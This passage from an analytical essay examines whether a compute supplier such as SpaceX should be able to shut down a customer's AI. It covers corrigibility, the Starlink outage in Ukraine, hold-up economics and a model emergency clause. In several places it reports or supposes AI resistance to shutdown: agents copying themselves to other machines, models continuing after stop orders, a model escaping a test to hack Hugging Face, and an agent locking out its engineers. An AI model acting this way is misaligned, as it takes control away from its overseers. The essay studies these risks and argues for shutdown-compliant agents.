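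The terms of the contract could affect *q*. If the supplier could stop the system only after an independent panel had found serious harm, a stop would be strong evidence of harm, and an agent like this one would have good reason to accept it. A stop under a right to leave for any reason would be much weaker evidence.

This does not imply that an AI should resist its supplier, because the calculation assumes that the agent is right about what its users want. An agent with a mistake like the one in Carey's example could mistake a safety shutdown for a commercial one and resist it. This is a strong argument for building agents that stop without first judging the motives of whoever holds the switch. Corrigibility in Soares and colleagues' sense is closer to this design than the off-switch game is, but they wrote about an agent's own programmers and did not consider a supplier with different interests.

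### A valid contract and a compliant agent

A valid contract does not ensure that an AI agent will comply with a shutdown. SpaceX could have an enforceable right to take back its chips, and an agent running on them could still have a reason to prevent it. The agent would not be a party to the contract, and a court's judgment would not change its goals. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) adds to experimental evidence that some current models sometimes keep working after an instruction to stop, even when they have confirmed that the instruction is genuine.

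SpaceX could cut the power in Memphis without an agent's cooperation. The agent's incentives would matter more before the cut, when it might try to copy itself to another company's machines or persuade people to cancel the shutdown. A 90-day notice period protects the customer, but it would also give a resisting agent 90 days to try either.

Making an agent comply with shutdown orders also leaves open who may give them. Thornley assumes for simplicity that all humans want the same things, and acknowledges that this is false. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody. A submissive agent would shut down for a thief who had stolen an administrator's password. To build a corrigible agent, a developer must decide whose authority is legitimate, which no theorem about incentives can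 determine.

Suppose SpaceX told an agent running on its chips to stop, and Anthropic told it to continue. Even an agent willing to obey would need to know which company had the right to decide. The answer would have to come from the contract, the law or an instruction Anthropic had given in advance.

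## Whether a supplier should hold the switch

The case for letting a compute supplier stop a customer's AI rests on four premises:

- some AI conduct is dangerous enough that someone should stop it quickly;
- cutting compute helps to stop it;
- suppliers can act faster than courts or agencies;
- an extra check on model providers is worth its costs.

All four conditions have to hold for the same incident, which is demanding. A supplier may be able to act within minutes in a case where cutting off the compute it provides would achieve very little.

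### Conduct that needs stopping quickly

Hacking provides the best support for this premise. An AI agent can attack many organisations at once. In July 2026, one of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Sensemaker, an AI blog, relays Mozilla's account that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found 271 security bugs in one version of the Firefox browser, including one that had survived for 20 years. Mozilla was trying to make its browser safer, but a criminal could use the same ability to break into systems and do a lot of damage in a few days.

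Quick decisions to shut down a model usually rest on poor evidence. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the danger that led to Fable 5 being taken offline in June was real.

A small, brief stop can be worth making on weak evidence even when a complete shutdown is not. Suppose an alarm has a 5% chance of being real, and a real attack would do $1 billion of damage a day. Stopping the attack would prevent $50 million of damage a day on average. SpaceX's full fee from Anthropic is about $100 million a day, and the chips are presumably worth at least that much to Anthropic, so turning them all off would cost more than it saved. Turning off only the tenth of the chips where the suspicious activity was happening would cost about $10 million a day and might work just as well.

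### What cutting compute can stop

This premise is weak for Anthropic, because Claude would keep running on other suppliers' machines. It is stronger for a small model provider with one supplier, for an agent that has not spread beyond a known group of machines, and for a large training run, which a developer cannot easily move halfway through.

*Sensemaker* estimates that perhaps four or five companies can host a training run that needs several gigawatts of power. If so, those suppliers acting together could stop training at that scale by any developer that rents its computing capacity.

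But suppliers acting together could make the same mistake everywhere at once. Google and SpaceX develop their own models, so a joint decision to cut off a competitor might also break competition law. Both problems would be smaller if an outside body made the decisions and the suppliers only carried them out.

### Whether suppliers are faster

A supplier can act within minutes of deciding to. AWS took Parler offline the night after sending its warning, while a judge needed ten days to rule on whether AWS had to restore service.

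Agencies can also get a model shut down quickly. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day it received the Commerce Department's letter. A supplier that can act in minutes may take weeks to find out whether it should, as Microsoft did over the Israeli intelligence unit. Still, the model provider will usually be the first to know whether a shutdown is warranted.

The supplier has an advantage when the model provider refuses to act, cannot be reached, or has lost control of its own systems. Those cases are rare, but they are when people most need somebody else to have a switch.

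### The cost of an extra check

Anthropic's managers and directors have a financial reason not to withdraw a Claude model, and no outside investor can overrule them. A supplier could notice a danger that the managers and directors had convinced themselves was not real.

Each new holder of a switch can also use it wrongly. If each of Anthropic's four main suppliers had a 2% chance a year of cutting it off without good reason, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 8%. Anthropic could protect itself by renting spare capacity, but it would have to pay for that capacity every month.

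The rent that discourages a supplier from using the switch rashly also makes the supplier a less reliable check. If Claude became dangerous while SpaceX was earning $3.1 billion a month in rent, SpaceX would have a strong financial incentive to believe that everything was fine.

So the premises support a limited power to shut down a model in emergencies where the model provider has failed to act and the danger is on the supplier's own machines, but not a general right to judge whether a customer's AI is good for the world.

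### The argument from ownership

A supplier might argue that the machines are its property and that it should not have to use them for something it thinks is harmful. This argument does not depend on whether cutting off compute would stop the harm, just as a printer may refuse to print a racist pamphlet even though another printer will take the job.

Musk made this kind of argument in May, in posts reproduced in Willison's *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (2026). He compared the lease to SpaceX's practice of launching competitors' satellites on fair terms, and said SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". Similarly, Microsoft stopped helping with the Israeli unit's surveillance, though the surveillance may have continued.

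The argument is strongest before the parties sign a contract. SpaceX was free to turn Anthropic away, but after it signed, it was earning billions of dollars in return for giving up some of that freedom, and Anthropic had raised its customers' usage limits because it expected to have the chips.

It seems right that no contract can oblige a company to help with a grave wrong. A supplier that learned a customer was using its chips to design a biological weapon probably should not wait 90 days to act. But that does not mean the supplier should decide alone or owe nothing if it was mistaken. Owning the chips gives a supplier a good reason to want a way out of the lease, preferably one that lets the customer collect its files and find other machines.

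### An undefined standard with one judge

Willison raised the most obvious objection the day after the deal: "Presumably the criteria for 'harm humanity' are decided by Elon himself." Willison called this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic. A change in one person's opinion is much harder to plan for than a power cut, because a company can study how often power cuts happen.

*Sensemaker* develops the objection furthest, noting that Musk described no standard for a shutdown and no way to appeal one. Citing emails and testimony from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the blog also argues that his worries about AI have tended to focus on whichever competitor was ahead. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, testified that in the company's early days Musk repeatedly asked whether Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was evil. A few old emails are weak evidence of how Musk would treat Anthropic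 now, but he also used the word "evil" about Anthropic three months before leasing it a data centre.

Musk said that before the deal he spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff to understand what they did to make Claude good for humanity, and that he was impressed. That is better than no investigation, but he did not say what he had checked, so Anthropic cannot know what would change his mind.

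Supporters of the switch could answer that business contracts often contain vague standards, and that in some states a duty of good faith limits how a supplier applies them. *Sensemaker* accepts part of this, noting that companies tolerate vague morals clauses because arbitrators gradually define them. But arbitrators can only do that if the contract sends disputes to arbitration and the supplier must wait for a ruling before using the switch.

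### A supplier that competes with its customer

SpaceX owns the developer of Grok, so it could gain from taking Anthropic's chips, which would make Claude slower or scarcer and give Grok more machines. The Next Web pointed out that the short lease Musk described in May would let SpaceX take the capacity back if training Grok suddenly needed it. These incentives would make even an honest judgement by SpaceX that Claude was dangerous look suspicious.

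Some evidence supports SpaceX. Musk vowed in July not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX has since made the deal bigger and longer, which IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) contrasts with Musk's public criticism of Claude.

Money probably explains why SpaceX leaves Anthropic alone better than the vow does. *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now earns more than half its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Musk told staff to care most about how much money each chip earned. SpaceX has good reason not to interfere with Anthropic as long as Claude earns more per chip than Grok. That reason would disappear if Grok became more profitable or another tenant offered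 more.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Musk has reportedly used a switch like this before. SpaceX's Starlink satellites provide internet access in places without reliable networks, and Ukraine's army came to depend on them after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Musk used the switch that September, as Ukrainian troops advanced on the occupied city of Kherson, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025).

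Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Musk instructed a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas including Kherson. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian soldiers lost contact with each other, surveillance drones stopped transmitting, and artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser said troops failed to surround a Russian position at Beryslav as a result, though Ukraine later recaptured both places. One witness remembered an outage of several hours, and another remembered several days.

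SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify any errors. Musk had written on X a few months earlier that "we would never do such a thing". The three people who described the order were anonymous, and nobody has published a written record of it. But people near the front independently described the outage, so the dispute is mostly about its cause.

Reuters distinguished this from a better-known episode in Crimea that month. Walter Isaacson wrote in a biography that Musk had ordered coverage there switched off before a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had only refused a request to provide it, and Isaacson conceded that the book's account was flawed. The refusal was still serious enough for the Senate Armed Services Committee to look into it, as Dennis and Tiron (2023) reported in *Elon Musk's Starlink service denial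 in Ukraine war operation prompts Senate scrutiny*. Even so, refusing to extend a service is easier to defend than cutting off people who already rely on it.

The people who described the Kherson order thought Musk feared Russia would respond to Ukraine's advance with nuclear weapons. Some senior American officials had the same fear. Musk wrote publicly in early October that escalation could do "great harm to Ukraine and possibly the world". If that was his reason, he cut the service to protect humanity, and he later gave a very similar reason for reserving the right to Anthropic's chips.

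The decision was unsafe even if Musk's motive was sincere. He was weighing a nuclear war against a Ukrainian defeat, a judgment normally left to governments. Nobody outside SpaceX had agreed to the decision, and the soldiers it harmed had no warning. Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon during the outage to ask what was happening but got few explanations, and nobody at the front could tell whether the cause was a fault, a Russian attack or something else.

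The episode involved a battlefield network rather than a data centre in Memphis, and SpaceX had donated many of the early terminals, whereas Anthropic pays for its chips under a contract. The episode still suggests that SpaceX's staff would probably carry out a shutdown order quickly, and that Musk might give one without hearing from the people it would hurt.

Governments that rely on Starlink have since looked for better protection. The Pentagon signed a contract for Ukraine's coverage in 2023, and Poland uses several satellite providers despite the extra cost.

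### Hold-up and residual control

A switch is also worth money because it enables hold-up, which means using a partner's dependence on a deal to get better terms after the partner has committed to it. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) use a printing press as an example in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*.

The owner of a printing press leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day and spends $1,500 a day running it. Moving the press elsewhere would bring in the equivalent of only $1,000 a day. The owner's "quasi-rent", which is the lease payment minus both of these amounts, is therefore $3,000 a day.

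If a second publisher nearby would pay $3,500, the first can offer only slightly more, and the owner will still do best by accepting. The first publisher could take almost $2,000 a day from the owner this way because the press is already installed.

Klein and colleagues think the threats may more realistically come from the press owner. A newspaper with no other press available loses readers and advertising if it misses an edition, so the owner can demand more than $5,500. The threat works even if removing the press would be illegal and a court might stop it, because even a short stoppage is expensive. A model provider is in much the same position if a supplier can switch off its chips before a judge can rule.

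People who expect hold-up spend money to avoid it. The publisher might keep a spare press that it would not otherwise need. Contracts can help by sending disputes to arbitration or making a party post a bond that it loses if it cheats. A supplier that wants future customers also has a reason to protect its reputation. The most thorough solution is for one company to own both sides of the business.

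The paper's best-known example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. In 1919 the two companies signed a ten-year contract that set Fisher's price at its costs plus 17.6%, with compulsory arbitration of price disputes. Demand for closed car bodies then grew far more than either company expected. General Motors came to think it was paying too much, and completed its purchase of Fisher in 1926. Ronald Coase and other economists later disputed parts of this account, but the example illustrates how a detailed contract can fail when the market changes.

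In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) explain why owning an asset matters even when there is a contract. A contract assigns specific rights over the asset, but listing every right would cost too much, so some are left out. Grossman and Hart call these residual rights, and in their theory, owning an asset means having bought them.

Suppose SpaceX's lease did not cover what happens if the Memphis site has power for only half its chips. As the owner, SpaceX would decide which half to keep running. Anthropic could have negotiated a rule for this, but no contract can cover every situation.

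Grossman and Hart also point out that when one party gains residual rights the other loses them, which distorts their behaviour. Anthropic has less reason to adapt its software to SpaceX's machines if SpaceX can take them away. If Anthropic owned the data centre, it would have more reason to adapt the software, but it would also have to pay for the building and bear the loss if demand for Claude fell. *Sensemaker* still recommends ownership, as the only structurally robust protection against a supplier's disapproval.

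### The claim that SpaceX could triple the price

On the *All-In* podcast on 8 November 2026, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that if compute became scarce, SpaceX could cancel Anthropic's agreements on 90 days' notice and offer the same chips at two or three times the price. He thought Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese report. The full monthly fee of $3.1 billion would rise to between $6.2 billion and $9.3 billion.

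Palihapitiya expected compute to become scarce because newly elected Democratic governors might end tax breaks for data centres and slow their construction. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, had campaigned for a pause in approving new data centres. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns neoclouds are undercapitalized as stranded compute risk grows* (2026) quotes him as saying he owns land with power already connected, and that land would probably become more valuable if compute were scarce.

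Musk answered on X that either company can exit. If compute became cheap and plentiful, SpaceX's revenue would fall, and neither company should complain about how the gamble turned out.

Musk is right about the contract. Either company may use the exit, and both knew about it when they signed. Klein and colleagues use "opportunistic" only for unexpected breaches, which would exclude an ordinary cancellation. But having the same right to leave does not give the companies equal power. Each company's power depends on what it could do without the other, which changes with the market.

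The highest price Anthropic would accept from SpaceX depends on what it would lose by refusing. If it could immediately rent equivalent chips from another supplier, it would pay SpaceX no more than that supplier's price plus the cost of moving. If there were no other chips, it would pay up to what SpaceX's chips were worth to it.

Suppose SpaceX cancels and offers a new 12-month lease that neither side can leave early. The figures here are invented, apart from the current fee. SpaceX's chips are worth $7 billion a month to Anthropic before it pays for them. Equivalent chips elsewhere cost the current $3.1 billion a month, but Anthropic would have to spend $3 billion on moving and would have to wait *g* months after losing SpaceX's chips. In billions of dollars, its highest acceptable monthly price is:

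(7 × *g* + 3.1 × (12 − *g*) + 3) ÷ 12

If no replacement arrives during the year, Anthropic saves the cost of moving, and the highest price is simply $7 billion.

| Months without replacement chips | Highest monthly price | Multiple of the current fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.4 billion | 1.1 |
| 3 | $4.3 billion | 1.4 |
| 6 | $5.3 billion | 1.7 |
| 9 | $6.3 billion | 2.0 |
| 12 | $7.0 billion | 2.3 |

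SpaceX could double the price only if Anthropic faced about nine months without replacements. Because Anthropic would also have 90 days' notice, finding replacements would have to take about a year, which could happen in a serious shortage. Musk told an investment conference in November that SpaceX needs eight or nine months to bring a data centre into operation and that its competitors usually need two and a half years.

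SpaceX could not triple the price in this example, because Anthropic would lose less by doing without the chips. Even $7 billion is a generous estimate of their value. If compute took the same 55% share of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as in the first half, the company's total revenue was about $6 billion a month. A price of $9.3 billion would make sense only if Anthropic's revenue had grown enormously by the middle of 2027, or if it needed the chips so badly for its next model that it would pay out of savings. Neither is impossible for a company whose chief executive, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), claimed 80-fold annualised growth in early 2026.

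SpaceX also has a lowest acceptable price, which is whatever it could earn from another tenant or from Grok. The two companies would bargain between that price and the most Anthropic would accept. If another tenant would pay $6.2 billion, a doubled price would be the market price and would have little to do with Anthropic's special dependence on SpaceX. SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find other customers, which makes its threat to leave more believable but also suggests that part of any increase would come from general scarcity.

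In a glut of chips, Anthropic would have the advantage. SpaceX has already paid for its chips, and Roytburg says electricity is the only large cost of running them. SpaceX would therefore do better to accept a much lower rent than to leave them idle.

Musk's plans make a compute glut more likely. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) puts SpaceX's capacity at about 1.7 gigawatts in September and reports that Musk hoped to add about 10 more in 2027. He was asked about a report that Anthropic might leave after mid-2027, and said SpaceX would gladly take the compute back but he expected the opposite.

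A harm clause would upset this balance if it let SpaceX skip the notice period. Suppose Anthropic needs nine months to find replacement chips. With 90 days' notice, it would be without chips for six months and pay up to $5.3 billion a month to avoid that. With no notice, it would be without them for nine months and pay up to $6.3 billion a month. The power to call Claude harmful and shut it off at once could be worth about $11.7 billion to SpaceX over the year, even if SpaceX never used it.

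### A model clause

A contract could give a supplier a switch for real emergencies while making it much harder to abuse. The numbers in the clause below are suggestions that the two companies would have to negotiate.

| Part | Term | Objection it answers | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An AI system on the leased machines has contributed substantially to at least 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, or is running outside the model provider's control. The provider has also failed to contain it within two hours of a warning. | "Harm humanity" has no definition | The clause does not cover slower harms, such as mass unemployment |
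| Evidence | The supplier submits its own records. The panel's engineers may read the provider's logs, but the supplier may not. | The supplier cannot see what the model does, and might misuse the data if it could | A dishonest provider could alter its logs |
| Independent decider | Each company picks one panel member, and those two pick a third. None may have a financial interest in an AI company. | One person judges, and that person runs a competitor | The panel may be wrong, and qualified people without such interests are scarce |
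| Graduated steps | The supplier isolates the affected machines, then stops the model on all the leased machines, then ends the lease. The panel must find that each step has failed before it allows the next. | Innocent users suffer, and many alarms are false | Copies on other suppliers' machines keep running |
| Notice | Two panel members can approve isolation within an hour, for at most 72 hours. Ending the lease takes 30 days, during which the provider may copy out its weights. | Courts are too slow, but a sudden shutdown is dangerous | People using the isolated machines still lose service at once |
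| Review | The full panel hears the provider within 72 hours, or the machines go back on. Either company may then go to court. | The provider has no appeal | A wrongful stop can last three days |
| Disclosure | Both companies publish the clause. The supplier publishes its reasons within 48 hours of using it, without details that would help an attacker. | The supplier need not explain itself | The public cannot check what the supplier withholds |
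| Liability | A supplier that uses the clause wrongly pays the provider's lost profits. After any use, it may not run its own models on the machines or charge the provider more for 12 months. | The supplier could profit from a false alarm | The ordinary 90-day exit stays open |

Suppose an agent running on Claude starts copying itself between machines in Memphis at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. SpaceX's staff notice a surge of connection attempts from 2,000 GPUs and warn Anthropic. The agent has locked Anthropic's engineers out of their accounts, so they still have not contained it by 4 a.m. Two panel members approve isolating the GPUs by 5 a.m., and SpaceX disconnects them while the rest of the site keeps serving customers. On Monday Anthropic shows the full panel that it has regained control, and SpaceX reconnects the GPUs.

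If Musk instead read that Claude was putting people out of work and ordered his staff to switch it off, the clause would give him no right to do so, even if he was right that the job losses were harming humanity. Lawful changes to the economy are a matter for elected governments, and a private company should not be able to settle them by turning off a competitor's computers.

Some critics would prefer no clause at all, and large customers have won contracts close to that, as OpenAI did with CoreWeave. The critics' position is reasonable if governments can act quickly. If they cannot, somebody else must be able to disconnect a machine when the model provider has lost control of it, and the supplier is the obvious candidate because it is on site. The panel would need people on call every night, but that would cost very little compared with a lease worth tens of billions of dollars.

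The ban on raising prices is important because the standard remedy, a bond, would have to be huge. If abusing the clause could earn SpaceX $11.7 billion and the panel had an even chance of catching it, SpaceX would have to forfeit more than $23.4 billion to be worse off on average. Banning price increases is cheaper because it removes the profit from abuse. Enforcement should also be easier than it was for General Motors and Fisher, because the panel would only have to check that the price had not gone up, rather than work out a fair one.

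None of this prevents the price increase that Palihapitiya described, because SpaceX could still use the ordinary exit without mentioning harm. A longer notice period would help. If replacements took nine months to find, nine months' notice would leave Anthropic with no gap in compute, and the highest price it would accept would fall to about $3.4 billion a month. SpaceX would probably want something in return, and the longer period would bind Anthropic too. If compute became cheap, Anthropic would have to keep paying SpaceX's old price for nine months after deciding to leave.
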